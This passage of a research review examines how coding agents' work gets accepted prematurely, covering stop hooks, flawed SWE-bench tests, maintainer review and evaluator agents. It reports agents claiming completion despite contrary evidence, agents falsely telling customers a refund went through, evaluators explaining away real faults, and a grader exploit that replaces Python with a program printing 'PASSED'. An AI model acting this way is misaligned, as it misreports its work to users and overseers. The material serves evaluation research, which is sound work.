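| Tool use, older rule | 64.1% | 67.6% | 14 of 156 |
| Tool use, measurement required | 77.6% | 96.0% | 5 of 156 |
| Planner, coder and checker | 61.5% | 95.5% | 4 of 156 |

Under the older rule, agents could skip the measurements, and they produced no more correct parts than in a single attempt. Requiring them to see measurements of the final version raised both the share of correct parts and the reliability of their claims. This is good evidence that a check should cover the exact version the agent submits. A stop hook does this for code by running the tests after the last edit.

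The effect on silent failures alone is less certain. The drop from 14 to 5 narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and one of the four models, Qwen3.7-Max, rose from none to two. For two models, the runs under the older rule also took place three months after the runs they were compared with. The improvement in claim reliability was much larger than chance would explain (*p* < 10⁻⁹), although the same timing difference applies.

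Silent failures also clustered in two tasks. One specification, for an L-shaped bracket, could reasonably mean two different sizes. Excluding that task, the silent failure counts were 16 of 144 for single attempts, 2 for tool use with required measurements, and none for the checker. Most of the errors were large, such as a missing recess or a hole in the wrong place, so halving the permitted tolerances changed no verdicts.

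The rule also made the agents' confidence more informative. Average calibration error fell from 0.32 in single attempts to 0.09 when measurements were required. Qwen was the exception, reporting complete confidence whether its parts were right or wrong.

Even so, an agent can see the evidence and ignore it. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to make a flanged bushing (a sleeve with a collar at one end) with a hole through its full 30 mm length. The measurements showed that the hole stopped at 15 mm. In its final reply, the agent noted that this was half the required length, but still ended with "DONE". A harness that compared the length with the specification would have blocked that reply, but someone would have had to write the comparison first.

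### Different amounts of feedback for firmware

*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco et al., 2026) tests agents under four conditions that vary what an agent can learn before it has to stop. The agents wrote firmware, the software inside a device, for a simulated microcontroller. Each of the five tasks came with a plain-language description, and a hidden evaluator ran the finished controller against a simulated machine, such as a water tank. Seven models attempted each task three times per condition, making 420 runs.

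| Condition | Build, test and runtime tools | Submissions | Feedback from the hidden evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | Withheld | One | None |
| Self-verification | Available | One | None |
| Pass or fail | Available | Repeated, for up to an hour | Pass or fail only |
| Detailed feedback | Available | Repeated, for up to an hour | Details of what failed |

The self-verification condition is like a stop hook that runs the agent's own tests. The pass-or-fail condition is closer to a hook that runs tests the agent can't read, and repeated tries also give faulty code more chances to pass.

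In the simplest task, the agent controls a pump that fills a tank. The pump must start when the level is below 30 and stop when it is above 80. Between those levels, it must stay on or off as it was. It must also switch off if the sensor sends no valid reading for more than a second. An agent might test levels of 25 and 85, see both tests pass and submit a controller that handles the middle range wrongly. García-Carrasco and colleagues call such results "false greens". A hook that required only these two tests to pass would approve the faulty controller.

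They treat self-verification as the main condition, because it is closest to how an autonomous agent would work. Each model had 15 runs there.

| Model | Runs solved | Average number of self-test runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0 | 4.2 |

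GPT-5.4 tested the least and solved the most, so a rule based on the number of test runs would be a poor guide to whether the firmware works. This isn't evidence that testing hurts, because weaker models probably tested more when their code kept failing. With 15 runs per model and condition, only differences of roughly 45 percentage points or more are likely to reach statistical significance, so the order of the models in the middle is weak evidence of which is better.

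### Good work rejected and time spent

A strict rule can also reject correct code. In *FeatureArc*, when Claude Opus 5.5 ended a stage with one of its own tests failing, the code was correct about two-thirds of the time. A hook that required those tests to pass would have sent all of that correct code back. In the design experiment, the checker withheld approval from 11 of the 96 correct parts, while the simpler rule that required measurements withheld it from none.

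Flaky tests make this worse in large projects. If each of the 124 tests in the expense-tracking application failed by chance once in a thousand runs, and the failures were independent, a correct version would fail the suite about 12% of the time (1 − 0.999¹²⁴). The agent would then look for a fault that doesn't exist, and might change correct code or disable the test. A script can reduce the problem by rerunning a failed test before blocking the agent, but it will occasionally miss a real, intermittent fault as a result.

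Every check also takes time and money. Claude Code's stop hook runs whenever the model finishes a reply, even if the user only asked a question, and its script can run for up to ten minutes by default. In the design experiment, the average attempt with required measurements used about 13 times as many input tokens as a single attempt (2,821 versus 211) and twice as many output tokens. Developers can save time and money by running a few fast tests at every stop and the full suite only before the agent submits its work.

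Some rules, such as the context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, lose their purpose when the model changes. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, which can go stale as models improve. A rule that the build must succeed is less likely to become outdated, because it describes the software the user needs rather than a weakness of one model. After each model update, developers can check rules that force restarts or extra rounds by running the same tasks with and without them and comparing the results on tests the agent hasn't seen.

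## Benchmark tests and human review as the final check

Most of the premature acceptance rates given so far depend on a hidden evaluator, whose tests can have the same faults as an agent's own.

Hidden tests that accept incomplete code make an agent's own check look more reliable than it is, and hidden tests that reject complete code make it look less reliable. Let *R* be the measured pass reliability, *u* the share of hidden passes that are really wrong, and *v* the share of hidden failures that are really correct. Then

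true pass reliability = *R*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *R*)*v*

In the replayed runs on SWE-bench Verified, *R* was about 70%. If 10% of the hidden passes were for incorrect code and every hidden failure was for incorrect code, the true figure would be 63%. If 10% of the hidden failures were for correct code as well, it would be 66%. Weak hidden tests can also make the miss rate look too low, because code with a defect that neither the agent nor the benchmark tests for is recorded as correct code that rightly passed.

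### How a faulty patch passes

SWE-bench takes each task from a pull request in which a project's developers fixed an issue. Their fix serves as the reference patch. To grade an agent's patch, the benchmark runs the test files that the developers changed in that pull request. Some of these tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, give an example from the plotting library seaborn. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the issue asked for it to cope with missing data. One agent's patch, simplified, did this:

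```python
x = data["x"].dropna()       # remove missing x values
y = data["y"].dropna()       # remove missing y values
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError
```

| Missing data | Result with the patch | Covered by the original test |
|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* in the same row | Fits the remaining rows | Yes |
| Only *x*, in one row | Stops with an error | No |
| *x* in one row, *y* in another | No error, but can pair the wrong values | No |

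The patch passed, although it failed on an ordinary case that the issue covered. Yu and colleagues added a test for the case in the middle row of the table. The result in the last row follows from the code and is arguably worse for a user, who would get a plausible curve through the wrong points. Removing the whole data row whenever either value was missing would have handled all three cases.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

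Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, estimated how common such patches are on SWE-bench Verified:

1. They collected 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests.
2. They ran each project's full test suite instead of only the files changed in the pull request. 68 patches (7.8%) failed tests that the developers' fix passed.
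3. Their tool, PatchDiff, had a language model write tests that one of the two patches passed and the other failed. It found such a test for 260 of the agents' patches (29.6%).
4. They inspected 77 of these 260 patches by hand.

Different behaviour is not always wrong. Of the 77 patches, 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were correct. The other 51 could not be judged right or wrong because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question.

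Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else. In the mathematics library SymPy, for example, creating a point with evaluation switched off wrongly produced an error about imaginary coordinates. One agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but the program also accepted points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

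Only 6 of the 22 were partial fixes, so most of the hidden faults in this sample did not come from missing work. The tasks were mainly short bug fixes, which give an agent less to leave out than a feature request with several requirements.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, counting only the certain cases, and that these inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

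*UTBoost* took a similar approach. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case where an agent's patch and the developers' patch gave different results. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though 93 professional developers had screened the benchmark. On those 26 tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found a bug in the program that reads the test results. It misread the names of tests whose output ran over two lines, so their failures could go uncounted. Fixing the bug exposed more wrong patches, bringing the total to 169 on SWE-bench Verified and 176 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks. The corrections changed 11 of 45 rankings on Verified, though often by small margins. The top two agents, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6% after the corrections.

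### Writing new tests for each patch

Extra tests written in advance can catch only the mistakes their author anticipates. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5.5 examine each passing patch for requirements it might break. The model wrote a test for each suspected fault, and the test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the agent's patch failed it. A second agent then checked whether the task required the tested behaviour, without relying on the reference solution.

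| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Judged wrong | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5%, 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7%, 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4%, 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7%, 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4%, 16.5% |
| Total | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6%, 33.2% |

The high figure for DeepSWE is surprising, because its designers wrote new tests by hand to avoid the weak ones that come with pull requests. Its tasks are long, and a longer list of requirements probably leaves more gaps between tests. (The SWE-Marathon figure rests on only two tasks.)

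In one case, a benchmark's hidden tests checked only that compressed data was shorter than a comparison file. An agent's patch shortened the data by cutting off the end, which left a file that nobody could decompress.

These percentages depend on how a model interpreted each task. Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, in which they took each test that had exposed a faulty patch and reran it on every other patch for the same task. It rejected 1,863 patches on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit had rejected only 49% of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear requirements in the task descriptions. The audit also covered only passing attempts, so it could only lower scores.

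Another method, SWE-ABS, adds tests to each task before examining any agent's patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that it rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified (19.8%). Estimates for this benchmark therefore range from about 8% to 20%, but they use different sets of patches and different rules about what counts as wrong, so their average would mean little.

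### Tests that reject correct code

Adding tests can also create new mistakes. Before the main SWE-ABS evaluation, its developers found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to details of the reference patch, so an agent could have solved one of those tasks in a different way and still failed. They revised or removed those tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the same problem in the benchmark's original tests. The company examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

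- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a working solution with a different function name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three faults in a SymPy function, but the task described only one of them.
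- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Choosing tasks that the model often failed also made weak tests harder to find, since a task with weak tests is easier to pass and so was less likely to be chosen.

Another reason OpenAI dropped the benchmark was that models had seen some of the answers in training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their fixes from memory. A model that remembers the developers' fix can supply a function name that isn't in the issue, which helps it pass overly strict tests. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

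OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken because their tests are too strict or too weak, or because their descriptions are misleading or omit requirements. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's agents did so in 4.1%.

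This affects the evidence on overconfidence because Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. In an extreme case, 30 of those tasks would be broken, and the tests would have rejected a correct patch in every one.

| Model | Measured success | Success in the extreme case | Model's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 65% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 52% | 77% |
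| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 57% | 61% |

All three models would still be overconfident, though Claude would be only slightly so. The real correction is probably much smaller, because some of the broken tasks have weak tests, which inflate success rates. Wrong labels also tend to push the AUROC towards 0.5, so the models may have ranked their patches somewhat better than the study suggests.

### Repairing SWE-bench Pro

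In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Many repairs added a missing requirement to the task description. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the new description alone. Most of the other repairs fixed the grading software.

One of the removed tasks was to build a cache, a store of recent results that saves a program from fetching them again. The hidden evaluator's tests covered only what happened when the cache failed. A stub that stored nothing and never found anything would have passed, even though the evaluator was meant to catch such unfinished code.

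Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, but some of the passing patches may still be incomplete. The engineers removed tasks whose tests they found too weak, but with one exception they did not strengthen any tests. They looked for weak tests mainly by reading the tests and the reference patch, which is less likely to expose a subtle gap than writing a new test for each patch, as Yao and colleagues did.

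The new version also closes a way to cheat the grader. The old one ran the tests on the same virtual machine the agent had used, so a scripted agent could get full marks without changing any source code by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now apply the patch to a clean copy of the project and run the tests there.

### Review by maintainers

Code can pass every test and still be unfit for use. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human judgement in two studies.

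METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's reviewers then examined 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged without further work.

Of the four patches that passed, only one had missing or incorrect core functionality. All four lacked adequate tests, three had faulty or missing documentation, three had problems with formatting or type declarations, and two had other weaknesses in code quality. The reviewers estimated that each patch would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, while the projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. Four patches are too few to give a rate, but they show that a patch unfit to merge may still do what the user asked.

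In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for issues in those projects. They also reviewed 47 human-written reference patches that the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions averaged 24 percentage points lower than scores based on tests.

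The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: failure to resolve the issue, damage to other code, or poor code quality, such as a style that didn't match the project's. Only the first two are directly relevant to premature acceptance as defined here, unless the user also asked for a particular style or documentation.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how much passing code is incomplete.

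### Limits of human review

A critic could reply that human review is too inconsistent to serve as ground truth. The maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches their own projects had accepted. On average, they rated the human-written patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they often disagreed only about the last details. They also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code.

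Inconsistency alone doesn't explain the results, because the same maintainers accepted human patches more often than AI patches that had passed the tests. But that comparison favours the humans, who had usually revised their patches after feedback, while the models had a single attempt. A maintainer might also have recognised a human patch that was already part of the project. METR says that better prompts and a chance to respond to feedback might remove many of the problems.

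The other objection to human review is the time it takes. To repair SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on a fixed set of tasks. Reviewers who checked patches instead of tasks would have to start again for every new model, whereas a test suite can grade a new patch in minutes.

Researchers could test every run and have people review a random sample. They could use the sample to estimate *u* and *v* in the formula above and correct the measured rate. If reviewers found that 10 of 100 randomly chosen passes were wrong, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Reviewers would need to base their verdict only on whether the code met the request, and record style separately.

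### Newer benchmarks

Some benchmarks from late 2026 include steps meant to prevent these problems while the tasks are being written. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), one author writes the tests and another separately writes the reference solution, both from the same description of what the software should do. This makes the tests less likely to depend on details of one solution. Human reviewers then check the tasks before and after trial runs by four coding models. A mistake in the shared description could still reach both the tests and the solution.

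Other benchmarks check whole applications. In *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), agents add features to apps or fix bugs in them. The benchmark then builds each app and tests its behaviour, partly through the user interface. These tests can expose stubs. DeployBench does much the same for research code.

*JoyFrontBench* (2026) breaks requests for web pages into small requirements, with 2,596 criteria across 100 specifications. Scoring each criterion separately can show that an agent met four requirements but missed a fifth, which a single pass or fail can't show. Before finalising each specification, the benchmark's developers had a model build the page and tested its main functions by hand, which exposed gaps in the specification.

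Tests are hard to set up for some projects, so *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) uses a model to score each patch against a list of criteria without running the code. Scoring a patch typically costs a fraction of a cent. The scores ranked 15 systems on one benchmark similarly to tests, but the paper says it has not established that, beyond this agreement, the scores measure how well a patch meets its requirements. Researchers would need scores that provide information beyond test results to find the incomplete patches that tests accept.

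*SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates the tests that agents write by measuring whether they accept correct patches and reject incorrect ones. It uses 82,579 patches from real agent runs, rather than the deliberately planted faults used in mutation testing. However, a patch counts as correct if it passes the official tests, so an agent's test would be penalized for catching a fault that the official tests missed.

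Researchers will therefore need to revise published rates of premature acceptance as hidden tests improve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends running strengthened tests on stored patches from every system being compared, including old ones. Researchers who also store the agent's decision to stop can recalculate how often it was premature without repeating the runs.

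## Separate agents as reviewers

A developer who asks for a new feature usually has no hidden evaluator to run, but can use an evaluator agent, a separate model instance that only tests and grades another agent's work. Spotify's model judge was a simple version that compared the finished changes with the prompt. A new instance avoids the extra leniency that models show toward code they have just written, but Kaddour and colleagues found that fresh instances were still far too optimistic about patches. A second agent is therefore most useful if it has better evidence than the first or makes different mistakes.

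### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a harness that splits the work of building a web application among three agents. In the company's earlier harness, the coding agent marked its own features as passing. The engineer noticed that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre.

1. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification of the whole product. It avoids detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there would affect everything built on it.
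2. The generator picks one feature for its next "sprint" and proposes what it will build and how to verify it.
3. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents revise it until they agree. They settle this "sprint contract" before the generator writes any code. In one project, the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria.
4. The generator writes the code, assesses its own work and hands it over.
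5. The evaluator opens the running application through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, type and take screenshots in a browser. It uses the features as a person would, and also tests the server's replies and the contents of the database.
6. The evaluator grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each grade has a hard threshold. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails, and the generator gets a detailed account of the faults.

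Because of the separate thresholds, a handsome page can't make up for a feature that doesn't work.

In the expense-tracking example, an evaluator that chose JSON, clicked "Export" and opened the file would have found it empty. The evaluator would have caught the deleted expenses only if the contract mentioned them. The contract comes from the planner's specification, so if the planner dropped that requirement, it would probably never reach the other two agents.

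### The game maker and the music program

The engineer gave the same one-sentence prompt to a single agent and to the full harness, both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The prompt asked for a retro video game maker with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games.

The single agent's program looked right at first, but the games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to input, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. Nothing on the screen showed this fault. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but the engineer could move a character and play in the program it produced. The character sometimes overlapped with a platform, and one level had a wall too high to jump.

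This demonstration had only one run on each side. The harness added a planner, contracts, an evaluator and a much larger budget together, so the comparison can't show which of them fixed the game. The two runs also had different targets, because the planner had turned the sentence into 16 features. A fairer test of the evaluator would give a single agent the same specification and budget.

For the second demonstration, the engineer used Claude Opus 4.6 and removed the sprints, so the evaluator checked the whole application after each long round of building. The task was to build a music production program that runs in a browser, and the run took about four hours and cost $124. In its first report, the evaluator praised the design but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In its second, it found that the record button switched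 on and off but captured no sound from the microphone.

The record button was a stub, and a test that only checked whether the button changed state would have passed. The generator had tested its work before handing it over, so the evaluator caught a fault that the generator's own validation had missed. The account doesn't include a count of the faults the evaluator missed.

### Making an evaluator strict

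Separation alone did not make the evaluator reliable. "Out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent," the engineer writes, referring to quality assurance, or testing software before release. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then rationalized them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious cases.

The engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to prevent them. After several rounds, the grading seemed reasonable, though the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Anthropic reports that making a separate evaluator sceptical was far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. But Anthropic doesn't give the evaluator's miss rate or say how much good work it rejected, so the new prompt may have improved its judgement or only made it harsher, as with the bug-seeking prompts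 discussed earlier.

The evaluator also became less useful when the model improved. With Opus 4.5, the applications were near the limit of what the generator could build alone, and the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could build more by itself, and the evaluator was an unnecessary expense on tasks well within the model's ability.

This is partly because an evaluator of fixed quality can start to reject more correct work than wrong work as the generator improves. If 31 of 100 candidates are correct, an evaluator as accurate as the average first check in Luo and colleagues' terminal study sends back 42 wrong candidates and 3 correct ones. If 90 are correct, it sends back 6 wrong ones and 9 correct ones.

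### Judges that only read the record

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested model judges that could only read the record of an agent's run and decide whether the agent had completed its task. Most of the runs came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks were false successes, in which the agent reported success without completing the task. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund.

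Five judge models read the records under five different prompts. Advani also trained simple text classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how strongly each word or pair of words indicates a false success. In a second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents use email, payment and shopping apps through an API (a set of commands that programs can send to each other). For AppWorld, the judges and classifiers received only the sequence of commands.

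| | Customer service | API traces |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to tell apart | False successes and real successes | False successes and admitted failures |
| Best judge (AUROC) | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Classifier, on tasks absent from its training (AUROC) | 0.83 | 0.95 |

In customer service, no judge exceeded 0.65 even with the full task specification, so missing instructions do not explain the poor results.

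Advani thinks this happened because the judges relied on confident language. They rated runs that ended with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. The API traces had no closing messages, and Advani believes the judges treated long, complex sequences of commands in them as a sign of success. Many of the false successes in these traces consisted mostly of commands that read data and changed nothing.

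The API result doesn't show that judges miss unfinished work, because every run in their test set had failed. The runs differed only in whether the agent had recorded "success" or "fail" at the end. A perfect judge of completion would have given them all the same verdict and scored 0.5, close to the judges' 0.54. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it can predict which failing agents will claim success. The agents also ran on older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and newer coding agents may leave different traces.

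One of the customer-service comparisons also overstates the classifier's lead over the best judge. Advani reports that when 10% of runs were flagged for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the judge caught 13%. But false successes made up nearly half of the judge's test set and only about 7% of the classifier's, so flagging 10% of the judge's set could have caught little more than a fifth of its false successes, even with perfect judgement. The classifier's lead in AUROC is unaffected because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes.

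The classifiers also have limits. When Advani trained one on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to just under 0.7. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style changed roughly 20–25% of verdicts from both classifiers and judges. Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose runs for people to review, and checking the system's state directly when more is at stake.

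False successes made up only 3% of failures in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats the value of outside checks as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from 15 cases in a single domain.

### Better evidence or a better judge

Anthropic's evaluator used the application, while Advani's judges read about what an agent had done. This difference suggests that running the software matters more than which model judges it. Testing this would require varying the evidence and the judge separately.

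Guo and colleagues varied the evidence given to reviewers in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. When reviewers got well-organised but unchecked evidence, they caught more faulty patches but also rejected more correct ones. When they got the results of the benchmark's official tests, five of six reviewers caught more faulty patches and rejected fewer correct ones across 122 new cases, and two judged every case correctly. Larger reviewers were not consistently better. This is good support for the importance of evidence, but official test results nearly reveal the correct verdict. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit and say that producing equally reliable checks without those tests is the main bottleneck.

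Some systems now base the judge's verdict on running the code. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes an evaluator agent that clicks through finished web pages and passes or fails each item on a checklist. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) divides a security review between two agents. The first writes scripts that attack the program, without predicting what will happen. The harness runs the scripts and records the results, and the second agent looks for security violations in that record. The second agent's job is narrower because it judges what the program did and doesn't have to work out from the source code what it might do.

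A second review without tests adds little for a strong agent. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches with instructions not to run tests. The number of solved tasks rose from 380 to 385 out of 470, with seven tasks gained and two lost. The study had no matching group that could run tests, so it doesn't show how much the prohibition limited the gain.

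Being able to run the program doesn't guarantee a good check either. The Claude 5.5 reviewers that Shen and colleagues studied could write and run their own tests, yet even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. At each setting, half of the reviews included at most one or two test runs. Such a reviewer still improves the code that gets through. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, 83.3% would be correct before review, compared with 90.9% of those accepted by Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Each review would cost about 9 cents.

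The choice of reviewer also matters when no one runs the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A reviewer then read each solution without running it and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
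| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review helped Codex most. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had been correct.

These reviewers were free to rewrite the program, so a strong one could improve the score just by solving the problem again. Claude scored 89.7% when reviewing Codex's drafts, close to the 91.4% it scored alone, which fits this explanation. Using Claude alone also cost about half as much per task ($0.23) as having Claude review Codex's drafts ($0.44).

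Together, these results support giving a reviewer reliable test results where possible, but they don't show that the reviewer's ability is unimportant. Without reliable tests, the reviewer has to decide what to run, and a weak or hurried one may choose a check that the faulty code passes.

### Working out the request from the patch

A reviewer that reads the request first may see in the code what it expects to find. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, try to avoid this by hiding the request. Their system, RETRACE, works without running tests:

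1. From the issue and the record of the run, but without the patch, the model reconstructs the reasoning behind the repair and what the agent intended to change.
2. From the patch and a version of the record that leaves out the issue, the model describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
3. The model compares this description with the real issue and labels the two the same, partly the same or different.
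4. If they don't match, the model works out whether the reasoning, the code or both need revision and sends the agent a plan.

For the expense-tracking code, the second step might produce the description "users can download their expenses as CSV for a range of dates, and a JSON option returns an empty list". Comparing this description with the developer's request would reveal both the stub and the missing rule about deleted expenses.

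Li and colleagues tested RETRACE on SWE-bench Verified, using all 500 tasks with one harness and 120 with another. They compared it with Self-Refine, the self-review method from 2023.

| Model and harness | Agent alone | With Self-Refine | With RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, mini-SWE-agent | 281 of 500 | 274 | 316 |
| MiniMax M2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 379 of 500 | 370 | 397 |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenHands | 45 of 120 | 64 | 68 |
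| MiniMax M2.5, OpenHands | 75 of 120 | 77 | 84 |

On mini-SWE-agent, ordinary review slightly reduced the number of solved tasks, while RETRACE raised it on a similar budget. This suggests that hiding the request, or giving more specific feedback, contributed to the gain. The third row is less favourable, because Self-Refine alone produced 19 of the 23 extra solutions. On a sample of 120 tasks, the agent solved 60 by itself, 68 with either the forward or the backward reconstruction, and 73 with the whole system.

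The same model wrote the patches, reconstructed the requests and compared them, so these gains did not require a second model. But Li and colleagues ran each setting only once and measured solved tasks without reporting how often the verdicts were right. The method can also miss errors when the developer left a requirement out of the issue, because the reconstructed problem can match the request perfectly while the code still does the wrong thing.

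### When writer and reviewer share errors

A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same defects as the first. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family share so much of their design and training that together they miss almost as many defects as one model would alone, particularly when the reviewer has no specification to compare the code with.

Suppose two checks each have a miss rate *a*, and their misses have a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The chance that both miss a defect is

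joint miss rate = *a*² + *ρa*(1 − *a*)

The table uses the rates from the earlier example, in which 31 of 100 candidates were correct. It assumes that both checks must approve a candidate and that the same correlation applies to correct candidates.

| Correlation | Wrong candidates passed by both | Correct candidates passed by both | Share of approved candidates that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
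| 0 | 15% | 81% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 86% | 59% |
| 1 | 39% | 90% | 51% |

Two independent checks would raise pass reliability from 51% to 71%. With a correlation of 0.5, more than half of that gain disappears.

Real models share errors, as Iyengar's eight judges did on mathematics questions. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that used multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so using different models may protect less against shared errors as models improve.

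Song's own experiment used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. One review by a fresh instance of Opus plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The records of the Opus-only reviews also lack the raw model output, and Song excluded one set of these reviews because its origin was uncertain.

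In a preregistered study, *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) found no benefit from using a second company's model as a verifier. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services and write its own tests. Fresh verifiers then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. The researchers measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected, averaged over five runs.

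| Author of the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh instance of the same model, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| Fresh instance of the same model, from the specification and then the code | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification and then the code | 85.1% |

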